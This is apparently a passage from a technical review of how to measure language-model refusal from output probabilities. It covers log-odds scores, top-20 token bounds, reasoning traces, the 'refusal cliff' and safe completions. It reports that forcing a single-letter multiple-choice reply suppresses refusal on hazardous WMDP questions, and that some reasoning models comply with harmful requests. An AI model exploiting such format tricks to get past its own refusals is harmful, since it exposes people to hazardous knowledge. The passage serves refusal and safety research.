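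$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. Log-odds of zero mean that the refusal openers have a combined probability of one half. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses the same log-odds to detect changes in the tendency to refuse that a yes-or-no refusal rate would miss.

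Arditi and colleagues also used the score to filter their validation and test sets, removing harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless prompts that scored above zero. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about prompts whose first-token score doesn't match the harmfulness of the request.

Other researchers compare refusal openers with a second set, $\mathcal{C}$, of tokens that usually open an answer. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, use this margin:

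$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}$$

Log-probabilities give the same margin as the logits $z_t$, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels out. The margin depends heavily on the word lists, which differ between studies. Foo and Lee include "Unfortunately", "As" and "No" among their refusal openers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) leaves these out and includes "unable" and "won't". Its answer openers include "First" and "Step", while Foo and Lee's include "Certainly" and "Yes".

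Neither list of answer openers includes "The", which may be a serious gap. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that "The" opens 31.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's non-refusal responses on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If "The" has a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.06, "Sure" 0.03 and "Here" 0.01, the log-odds score for "I" is −2.75, which correctly indicates that a refusal is unlikely. But the margin between "I" and the pair "Sure" and "Here" is +0.41, which wrongly indicates that a refusal is likely.

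A longer opening is more specific than a single token. Habibi and colleagues score "I can't", which is three tokens for Llama 3.2, by multiplying the probabilities of "I", of "can" after "I", and of "'t" after "I can". This excludes answers that begin with "I" but continue differently, but it also excludes refusals that begin "I'm sorry". Lu and colleagues add up the probabilities of several phrases, which counts some responses twice if the list includes both a phrase and a longer one that begins with it.

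### What a top-20 list can rule out

If a refusal opener is missing from a list of the 20 most likely tokens, its probability can't exceed either the twentieth token's probability or 1 minus the sum of the 20 listed probabilities.

Suppose the twentieth most likely token, the last on the list, has a log-probability of −9.9, or a probability of about 0.00005. If "Sorry" is not on the list, its probability is at most that. Establishing the same bound by sampling would take about 60,000 responses in a row that did not open with "Sorry". If five refusal openers are missing from the list, their combined probability is at most 0.00025.

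The bound is weaker when the model has many plausible first tokens. In the worst case, all 20 listed tokens and one missing token are equally likely, so the missing token has a probability of 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Establishing even this weaker bound by sampling would take more than 60 samples.

However, a bound on the probability of common refusal openers does not limit the probability of refusal, because a model may begin a refusal with "This request" or "The information you want", and a list of common openers will not include "This" or "The". The observer can find such openings by sampling some responses first, but may miss others.

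### How well openings track refusals

Several older models begin nearly all their refusals with one of a few phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The probabilities show a similar pattern. In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama 3 8B over many requests. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless ones, the probability was much more spread out, and the most likely token, "Here", averaged only 0.26. These averages don't show whether first-token probabilities can identify which harmful requests the model will answer, since an average of 0.95 could include a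 few prompts on which "I" is very unlikely.

A useful opener must also be rare among answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checks this on repeated responses from two models. The large majority of refusals, and almost no answers, opened with "I" for Llama 3.1 8B and with "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B. In Foo and Lee's data from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts spoken requests, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers opened with "I".

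The margin $G$ was less accurate than this separation might suggest. Foo and Lee compared its sign with the labels that two other models gave to 180 outputs, and the sign matched the labels for 81% of them. Agreement rose to 97% for outputs whose margin was above 3 or below −3. It was only 70% for 60 outputs produced after the researchers removed a direction from the model's hidden states. Most of those outputs had margins near zero. The word lists may be part of the problem, because when a model is about to start an answer with a word on neither list, the sign of the margin depends on tokens the model is unlikely to use.

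Margins are also hard to compare between models, so a higher margin is weak evidence that one model refuses more often than another. Ultravox, another model in the study, had an average margin of 13.1 on harmful requests and refused 83% of them, while Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.9 and refused all of them.

Habibi and colleagues ran the largest of these checks. They collected responses from Llama 3.2 3B to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled 3,516 responses as refusals. The model answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts, so whether a prompt was harmful often didn't match whether the model refused it. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals. Its log-probability was a much weaker predictor, with an AUROC of 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect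 predictor gives 1.

Coverage of 88% and an AUROC of 0.764 are compatible in principle, because coverage ignores the answered prompts. The low probabilities that Habibi and colleagues report for "I can't" are harder to explain. When they predicted the phrase's log-probability from hidden states, the best cutoff between refusals and answers was about −28, which is a probability of less than one in a trillion. They note that the log-probability is low even on prompts the model refuses, but a model that opens most of its refusals with "I can't" should normally give the phrase a high probability on those prompts. One possible explanation is that they used different prompt formats for scoring and for generating responses. If so, a correctly computed score might predict refusal better than 0.764 suggests.

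### Detecting toxic prompts from the first token

In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) directly compared sampling with first-token logits. They wanted to detect toxic prompts without the extra computation of running a second model. They reasoned that even when a model answers a toxic prompt, its refusal probability is likely to be higher than for a harmless one.

Researchers first ran a small test with Llama 2 on 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts with human labels. For each prompt, they sampled 100 responses and calculated the share that opened with a refusal phrase. They also recorded the logits of "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I" as the first token. With the best cutoff for each measure, the share of refusals correctly classified 80.5% of the prompts as toxic or benign, and the individual logits correctly classified 75.5%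 to 81%, depending on the token.

The methods differed much more when Hu and colleagues allowed few false alarms. A provider that screens millions of mostly harmless prompts would block too many of them even at a false alarm rate of 1%. When at most 1% of benign prompts (one prompt in this test) could be flagged, using the share of refusals detected no toxic prompts, while using the logit of "I" detected 31%. Llama 2 refused some benign prompts in all 100 samples, which gave them the maximum score of 100%, so any cutoff that excluded them also excluded every toxic prompt. Logits have no such maximum and can still rank prompts that the model always refuses.

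Llama 2 probably did refuse those benign prompts nearly every time, and the 100 samples measured this correctly. They performed badly because they were used to predict whether a prompt was toxic, and Llama 2 refuses some prompts that aren't toxic.

For their main detector, Hu and colleagues used the logits of every token in the vocabulary. They converted each token's first-position probability $p_i$ to log-odds, rescaled the results, and trained a sparse logistic regression. This is a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero:

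$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, \text{Norm}\!\left(\log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right) + b$$

The detector was trained on about 5,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested on 4,721 benign and 362 toxic ones. For comparison, the table includes LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation API, which are separate systems for detecting harmful content.

| Detector | Toxic prompts caught at 1% false alarms | Toxic prompts caught at 0.1% false alarms |
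|---|---|---|
| Regression on all first-token logits | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 34.0% | 8.3% |
| LlamaGuard | 49.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 39.0% | 6.1% |

At the stricter limit, the regression caught 154 toxic prompts (42.5%) and the single logit caught 30 (8.3%). Small differences at this limit mean little, because it allows only four false alarms and a few unusual benign prompts determine the cutoff. For example, a version of the regression trained on 50 prompts caught 32.0%, and one trained on 1,000 caught 27.9%. The gap between the regression and the single logit is too large to explain this way. On a second dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the regression caught 66.9% at the same limit and the logit of "Cannot" caught 2%. A detector trained on one dataset and tested on the other still caught about a third of the toxic prompts.

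The regression seems to use more than the tendency to refuse. "Cannot" and "Unable" had weights among the top 1%, but the weight of "Sorry" was close to zero. Hu and colleagues also trained detectors on the logits of other models. The one based on GPT-2, which was not trained to refuse, still caught 9.4% of toxic prompts at the stricter limit. The first-token logits of any language model reflect the subject and style of the prompt, and a regression can learn which subjects tend to be toxic. Safety training does appear to add information, since the detectors based on Llama 2 caught more than 40%, and detectors generally worked better on models that were harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

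Much of the useful information was in unlikely tokens. When Hu and colleagues trained the regression on ordinary probabilities instead of log-odds or log-probabilities, it caught only 0.3% of toxic prompts at the stricter limit. A token's probability might rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand on toxic prompts, which is a negligible change in the probability but a large one in its logarithm. A top-20 list would omit most such tokens, so these results probably overstate what an observer with top-k access could achieve.

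Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, tested lists of the 20 most likely first tokens on an easier problem. They collected about 3,000 chats of four types: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. They classified each chat by finding the three others with the most similar first-token log-probabilities. The F1 score for harmful requests combines the share of them found with the share of flagged chats that were harmful. With the top 20 tokens, it was 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.995 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was 0.997 or higher for small open-weight models with full log-probabilities.

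These figures are weak evidence of how well refusals can be predicted. Kainan and Zychlinski call the harmful category "Refusal", but they labeled prompts by their source without checking whether each model refused them. The harmful requests and most of the ordinary ones also came from different datasets, so differences in subject and style could separate the two groups.

They also asked several small models for a cake recipe, with and without an instruction that forbade giving one. The instruction moved the first-token probabilities closer to those for harmful requests. Harmless requests with missing information, such as a request to translate a sentence that the user hadn't included, also resembled harmful requests. First-token probabilities may therefore indicate that a model is about to decline without showing whether the reason is safety or a lack of information.

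Most later detectors also aim to find harmful or manipulative prompts. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the output probabilities of the first few tokens. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses only the probability of the most likely first token, which differed clearly between ordinary prompts and attempts to get around a model's safety training. *SelfGrader* (2026) instructs a model to judge the prompt and reads the judgment from the logits of a few chosen tokens. It avoids fixed lists of harmful and harmless words because no list could cover every relevant token. Its logits measure a requested judgment, which could differ from the model's tendency to refuse in an ordinary conversation.

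### Where safety training changes the output

First-token scores work best if training a model to refuse mainly changes how its responses begin. Qi and colleagues measured this by comparing chat models with the base models that developers had trained them from. At each token position $k$, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

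$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chat model's probability for token $i$ at that position and $q_i$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. If training raised the probability of "I" from 0.10 to 0.95 and lowered all the other probabilities in proportion, the divergence would be about 2.0.

Both models must be given the same text for this comparison, so Qi and colleagues used the 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer written by another model. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Training had changed the models' probabilities most at the start of the response, where a first-token score is measured.

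The result covers the first few tokens, and the first may not be the most informative. Howard and colleagues give ten examples of refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which "sorry" is the third token and the word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh. The measurement also uses the text of a harmful answer, which the chat model would rarely write. The low divergence at later positions therefore shows that the two models would continue such an answer in similar ways, but not how much they differ over the later tokens of a refusal.

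Newer training methods can produce a different pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to consider safety in their written reasoning. Divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety-related prompts, but stayed low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent in writing before it decides how to respond. The divergence between versions of the model with and without the safety training was spread across the written assessment, peaked near the token where the model states its decision, and then gradually disappeared. For a model like this, an observer would learn more from the probabilities at the decision token than from those at the start of the response.

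## When the first token does not show the refusal decision

A first-token refusal score can be low just before a refusal, because the evidence is in a later token or in words that the score doesn't count. It can also be low because the model is about to answer a question that it would refuse in another form. Reading more of the output reveals a refusal only in the first case. Multiple-choice tests, reasoning models and partial answers provide examples of both.

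### Reading only the option letters

Many benchmarks ask multiple-choice questions and take the model's answer from the first token. The evaluator compares the log-probabilities of the option letters and records the letter with the highest one, so the model doesn't have to write a reply.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the answer choice with the highest first-token probability with the written replies of six chat models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. The rate was 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. The disagreement arose partly because models opened with a conversational phrase such as "Sure", and partly because they refused to answer. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios.

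An evaluator that compares only the first-token probabilities of the four answer letters can miss a refusal. Suppose, as an invented example, that "I" has a probability of 0.90, while "A", "B", "C" and "D" have 0.004, 0.002, 0.010 and 0.003. The evaluator records "C", although the four letters total only 0.019 and the model is probably about to write "I can't". The full first-token distribution would show the likely refusal.

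A model's answer sometimes comes after the first token. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Look at the Text* that Llama 2 models always began with a space token, and that Gemma 7B usually repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the recorded choices slightly more consistent across minor changes to the question, but the written answers were still more consistent. Gemma's first-token choices disagreed with its written answers on 56.8% of questions. Its MMLU score was 30.2% when measured by first token and 50.8% when measured by written answer.

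### Forcing a letter changes the decision

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, published in November 2026, describes a case in which reading further into the response would not help. The researchers made open-ended versions of the 3,668 multiple-choice questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, by removing the answer options and rewording the 830 questions that no longer made sense without them. They sampled ten responses to each open-ended question from Llama 3.1 8B and eight from Qwen3-8B. For the multiple-choice versions, they told the models to reply with one letter and counted a refusal whenever the most likely next token was not an option letter.

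Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended responses and Qwen in 1.3%. In the multiple-choice format, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open-ended responses. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused, so its open-ended refusals did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

On a test set of questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form, the correct letter had an average probability of about 0.77 and "I", which would begin a refusal, had less than 0.01. Llama was therefore not close to refusing the multiple-choice questions. Counting only the top token would not have shown this, because a model that gave "A" a probability of 0.5 and "I" a probability of 0.4 would also count as answering.

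The model's hidden states might still have been close to those that precede a refusal. To check, the researchers calculated a refusal direction $r$ from a separate set of refused and answered prompts and measured its cosine similarity to the hidden state $h$:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

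| Prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity to refusal direction, layer 11 |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, for reference | About 0.34 |
| WMDP questions it usually refuses, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless prompts, for reference | About 0.03 |

On this measure, the multiple-choice questions were almost indistinguishable from harmless prompts. The tuned lens, which converts a middle-layer hidden state into token probabilities, gave a similar result. In the open-ended format, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice format, it stayed near zero at every layer, while the correct letter's probability rose steeply between layers 15 and 18.

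Llama's internal refusal signal and first-token score were both low on the multiple-choice prompt, and it answered, so the letter it gave did not hide a refusal. The score was accurate for that prompt and would mislead only an observer who used it to predict Llama's response to the open-ended one. Later positions in the multiple-choice output don't contain that information either, so the observer has to ask the open-ended question.

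The instruction to give only a letter affected the probability of "I" more than the list of options did. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, this probability was about 0.5 on multiple-choice versions without the instruction and about 0.05 with it. Attention heads move information between tokens. Switching off the ten that contributed most to the option letters raised the probability of "I" from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, which suggests that choosing a letter interferes with refusing. The correct letter was still far more likely than "I".

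The evidence from Qwen is much weaker. Qwen's similarity to the refusal direction was near zero in both formats, and the comparison included only 67 questions that it had refused. Even for Llama, the researchers measured similarity at only one token position, so they could have missed a signal elsewhere. They also didn't measure the harm representation separately, so Llama may have represented a question as hazardous and still chosen a letter.

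### How much a reasoning trace affects refusal

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often called a reasoning trace, before it replies, so its first token belongs to the trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) lists opening sentences from one such model's traces. All the listed sentences begin with "Okay" or "Alright", whether the model went on to refuse or to help.

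To measure how much the rest of the trace matters, the study used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, plus 500 more borderline ones added for this experiment. Four open-weight models each wrote five traces per prompt and five final answers per trace, giving up to 25 answers per prompt from each model. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, detailed compliance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then compared the standard deviation across all the answers to a prompt with the standard deviation among answers that followed the same trace, averaged over the prompt's traces. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer scores 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace explains all the variation. If each trace instead led to an equal mix of zeros and ones, both standard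 deviations would be 0.5 and the choice of trace would explain none of the variation.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

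These reductions somewhat overstate the effect of the trace, because small groups tend to vary less than large ones. If 24 of 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.196 overall but averages 0.08 across five groups of five. This is a 59% reduction, even if the answer that scored 1 did so by chance. GPT-OSS-20B's 93% reduction is too large to explain this way, but chance could account for a sizeable part of the other three reductions.

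Individual prompts provide clearer evidence. For one harmful request, Yamaguchi and colleagues took five reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and sampled ten answers from each. With three of the traces, the model refused all ten times, and with the other two it fully complied all ten times. This would be extremely unlikely if the trace did not affect the outcome.

The refusal probability of a reasoning model is an average over all the traces it might write:

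$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \, P(\text{refusal} \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $c$ is a trace. An observer could calculate a refusal score at the first token of the final answer, but it would apply only to the trace the model had just written. In the example above, a perfect score would be 1 after three of the traces and 0 after the other two. If those traces were representative, the refusal probability would be 0.6, which no single score would show. To estimate it, the observer would have to sample many traces, which would bring back the sampling error that a first-token score was supposed to avoid. With five traces and a true value of 0.6, the standard error is about 22 percentage points.

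### Early and gradual commitment

Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for the point in a trace where the outcome becomes predictable. They cut traces off after the first sentence, the second, and so on, and had the model finish each shortened trace ten times. The test used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different traces led to different outcomes but answers from the same trace nearly always agreed.

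For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation between outcomes fell sharply near the beginning of the trace, often after a single sentence. Opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to consistent refusal in one case and consistent compliance in another. For GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually over the whole trace.

Training is one possible reason for the difference. The DeepSeek model was trained to imitate text from a larger reasoning model, and may have learned to produce text that resembles deliberation but has little influence on its answer. A second model distilled from the same larger model responded to the same opening sentences in broadly similar ways, which supports the idea that the effect is inherited from the larger model. OpenAI, in contrast, trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies. But GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice the size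 of the DeepSeek model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

In both models, the output distribution contains information about whether the model will refuse, but not at the first token. For the DeepSeek model, much of this information is in the probabilities of the words in the opening sentence. These are ordinary words such as "I'm" or "someone", so an observer would have to learn from many completed responses which of them tend to precede refusals. For GPT-OSS-20B, no single early position is enough to predict refusal. The first token of its final answer should be informative, since the outcome is nearly settled by the end of the reasoning trace, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test a first-token score at that position.

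### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked an internal refusal signal through the reasoning. They trained a linear probe to separate harmful requests that a model had refused from harmless requests that it had answered, using the last layer's hidden state at the final token before the answer. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token position to get a refusal score between 0 and 1.

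In models with weak safety training, the score rose gradually during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning and the answer begins. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Two of the models that showed it were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gave harmful answers to 32.0% and 31.2% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test. Before the drop, their scores were similar to those of related models with better safety training. The safer models Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

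Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the scores may partly reflect harmful subject matter, because all the refused examples in the probe's training data were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless. The probe was also trained at only one position, just before the answer, so its scores earlier in the reasoning may not mean the same thing.

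Results from Yamaguchi and colleagues give some support to this explanation. On the prompts they selected, the outcome for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was often settled after one sentence. If the same is true of Yin and colleagues' prompts, a score that stays high until the last few tokens is not tracking the outcome. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical language models, also separates the two signals. Signs of concern about safety appeared as the model read unsafe requests, including six that it went on to answer, while signs of an explicit refusal appeared only when the model refused, mostly at the start of the answer.

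Whatever the probe measures, a score at the first token of the answer would miss the earlier high readings. The output distribution may still reflect those readings, because they come from the last layer. An observer with full logits at every token of the reasoning could therefore train a similar probe without access to hidden states.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Few observers of commercial models have that access. Yang, Meier and colleagues limited their study of refusal, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), to an open-weight model, partly because proprietary models do not provide their unaltered reasoning.

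An observer who sees only final answers can still estimate the refusal probability by sampling, because each sample includes a new hidden trace. But they can't tell how much of the variation comes from the trace and how much from sampling the answer after it. If a model refuses 60% of the time, every trace might lead to a refusal with 60% probability, or 60% of the traces might always lead to a refusal and the rest never. Both cases produce the same mix of answers. To tell them apart, the observer would have to hold one trace fixed and sample several answers from it, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did.

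Hiding the reasoning trace also makes the answer harder to predict than it would be for someone who could read or resume the trace. For GPT-OSS-20B, knowing the trace reduced the average standard deviation from 0.045 to 0.003.

The observer may also not see the model's stated reason for refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from OpenAI's o3 in which the reasoning identifies the type of disallowed content and concludes that the model must refuse, but the user sees only a one-sentence apology. The stated reason may not be the real cause of the refusal, but an auditor who saw it could test it with other prompts.

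### Refusals without a standard opening

Even without hidden reasoning, an observer can miss refusals that don't begin with a familiar phrase. Howard and colleagues collected 8,512 refusals generated with greedy decoding from seven models, using three judge models to label the responses. They checked the refusals against a list of refusal openings, including phrases learned separately for each model. The list missed 715 of them, or 8.4%, in at least one run.

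| How the missed refusals opened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deflecting the request | 263 | 37% |
| Objecting to the request or its premise | 188 | 26% |
| Refusing explicitly in words not on the list | 181 | 25% |
| Appearing to comply, then declining | 31 | 4% |
| Appearing to comply, with no explicit refusal | 29 | 4% |
| Opening differently when the model ran again | 23 | 3% |

The list missed 20% of the refusals from Qwen2.5-7B but only 2.5% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, so a method that works on one model may fail on another. In responses that seemed to comply before refusing, the refusal typically began 22 tokens in. A longer list wouldn't solve this problem, because many real answers also begin with phrases such as "I can help".

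Temperature affects the wording of refusals as well as their frequency. Howard and colleagues took harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each. When the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of responses that were refusals fell from 95.6% to 92.5%, while the share that were refusals with a listed opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. Counting only listed openings would therefore greatly overstate the drop in refusals, because most of the change was in how they began.

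Searching the whole response for refusal phrases is not a reliable alternative. Yang and colleagues hand-labelled 50 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 25 of them as refusals. A phrase search found 9 of the refusals, while a safety classifier run on the responses found 21. The search wrongly marked none of the other 25 responses as refusals, and the classifier wrongly marked three. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports a bias in the other direction. Its phrase patterns agreed with human labels on 80% of 200 responses, but marked more responses as refusals than people did.

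### Safe completions and partial answers

Recent safety training has made the boundary between refusing and answering less distinct. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI replaced training that rewarded either a full answer or a refusal with a method it calls safe completion. As Yuan and colleagues explain, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of response:

- a direct answer to a harmless request
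- a safe completion, which gives general information but leaves out details that could enable harm
- a refusal that briefly explains itself and suggests alternatives.

In a second stage, the model receives a reward for each response:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ measures how well the response follows the safety policy and $h$ measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A response can score well on $h$ by offering useful alternatives. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a careful partial answer has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the partial answer.

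OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which GPT-5 is asked for technical details about igniting fireworks. The model begins with "Sorry" and declines to give the figures, then lists relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for choosing a supplier. A first-token score would correctly indicate that the model was about to decline something, but not how much help would follow. If a safe completion instead opened with "Here" and gave a general overview without saying that it was leaving anything out, the score would indicate an ordinary answer.

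Even when studies read the whole response, they differ on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) does not count a response as a refusal if it contains any of the requested information. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) classifies responses by whether they contain the harmful information. A general overview that omitted the dangerous details could therefore be an answer in the first study and a refusal in the second. The judge in *Refusal Steering* (2025) counts even a long, confident response as a refusal if it avoids the question.

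Yuan and colleagues avoid this choice by grading safety and helpfulness separately. A bare refusal gets 1 on their four-point helpfulness scale, general safety information gets 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised the average helpfulness of safe responses by more than one point, which suggests it made bare refusals much less common. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on training models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives.

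For a model trained this way, a single refusal probability leaves out much of what an observer would want to know. Two models might both refuse a prompt 20% of the time, but one might otherwise give full answers and the other cautious partial ones. The output distribution still determines how often each type of response occurs, but whether an answer is full or partial may depend on a detail that the model includes or omits hundreds of tokens into the response.

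### What judging whole responses costs

Yuan and colleagues graded 36,000 responses per model, four for each of about 9,000 prompts, using another reasoning model as the judge. As a check, they had people compare pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts, with three to five people judging each pair.

Sampling 100 responses of 300 tokens each to a single prompt requires generating 30,000 tokens and running a judge on all of them, whereas a first-token score takes one token. Reasoning models also generate a reasoning trace for every response.

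The delay can also matter when a provider needs to detect refusals as they happen. Howard and colleagues wanted to keep a model's greedy refusals while sampling its other responses at a high temperature. Generating a complete greedy response before deciding whether to sample a new one nearly doubled the time taken for prompts the model didn't refuse. Stopping as soon as the greedy response no longer matched a known refusal opening added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median time. A version that first used a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt added at most 0.5%, but it requires access to the model's internal states.

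## Probes compared on output logits and hidden states

The difference in accuracy between a probe on a model's hidden states and a probe on its output shows how much information an observer loses by seeing only the output. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple made the most direct comparison, but they tested what models reveal about images, not refusal. Studies of refusal and harmful content have compared only some levels of access to the model, or have changed the detection method along with the level of access.

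### Yes-or-no questions about images

Fedzechkina and colleagues showed a model an image, asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere, and told it to reply in one word. They tested three models that accept both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of information, while the image contains many facts that the question doesn't ask about. If a probe can find those facts in the output, they have leaked into it.

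The images were photographs and computer-generated scenes from CLEVR, in which three to ten objects vary in shape, size, colour and material. The researchers made blurred and noisy copies, which often changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". They trained linear probes to predict the type and amount of noise, the properties of the object in the question (the target), and the properties of the other objects (the background). They kept all questions about an image in the same data split so that a probe could not score well by memorising images.

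Each probe read one representation of the same step, the prediction of the first token of the reply. The largest was the hidden state. The smallest was the top two logits, in practice those of "Yes" and "No". In between were longer lists of logits and the tuned-lens logits of "Yes" and "No" at every layer, which require internal access. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR:

| What the probe reads | Noise type (accuracy) | Target colour (accuracy) | Target size (accuracy) | Number of background objects (average error) |
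|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "Yes" and "No" | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| 1 logit per layer (about 40) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| 2 logits per layer | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 15 logits per layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Simulated top-20 API, best result | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

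"Per layer" refers only to the length of the list. All the logits come from the model's final output.

Information that affects the answer was easiest to recover from the logits. A probe on the logits of about a dozen forms of "yes" and "no" removed 90% of the error in estimating the amount of noise. From the same logits, a probe identified the target's colour 36% of the time, well above chance, but the error in counting background objects was still 1.67. This order makes sense because noise changes the model's confidence in "Yes", and the model has to use information about the target to answer but doesn't need to count the other objects.

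The top two logits were much less informative. Fedzechkina and colleagues say these logits predict noise with high accuracy, but for Qwen3-VL-8B, using them reduced the error in the estimated amount of noise by only 22%.

Some questions named the target's colour, so an observer could read it in the prompt. Properties that the question named were easier to recover than those it left out, but probes could predict both kinds from the "yes" and "no" logits better than chance.

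With enough logits, probes could detect even background facts. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden state was 94% accurate at detecting whether a photograph contained a person the question hadn't mentioned. Accuracy was 92% with 13 logits per layer but only 58% in the simulated API, compared with 50% for guessing.

The hidden-state results come from the best layer, but the last layer was usually about as good. Most of the loss in the table therefore comes from using only some of the logits, as expected from the algebra of the output matrix.

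### A fixed list of logits and an API's top 20

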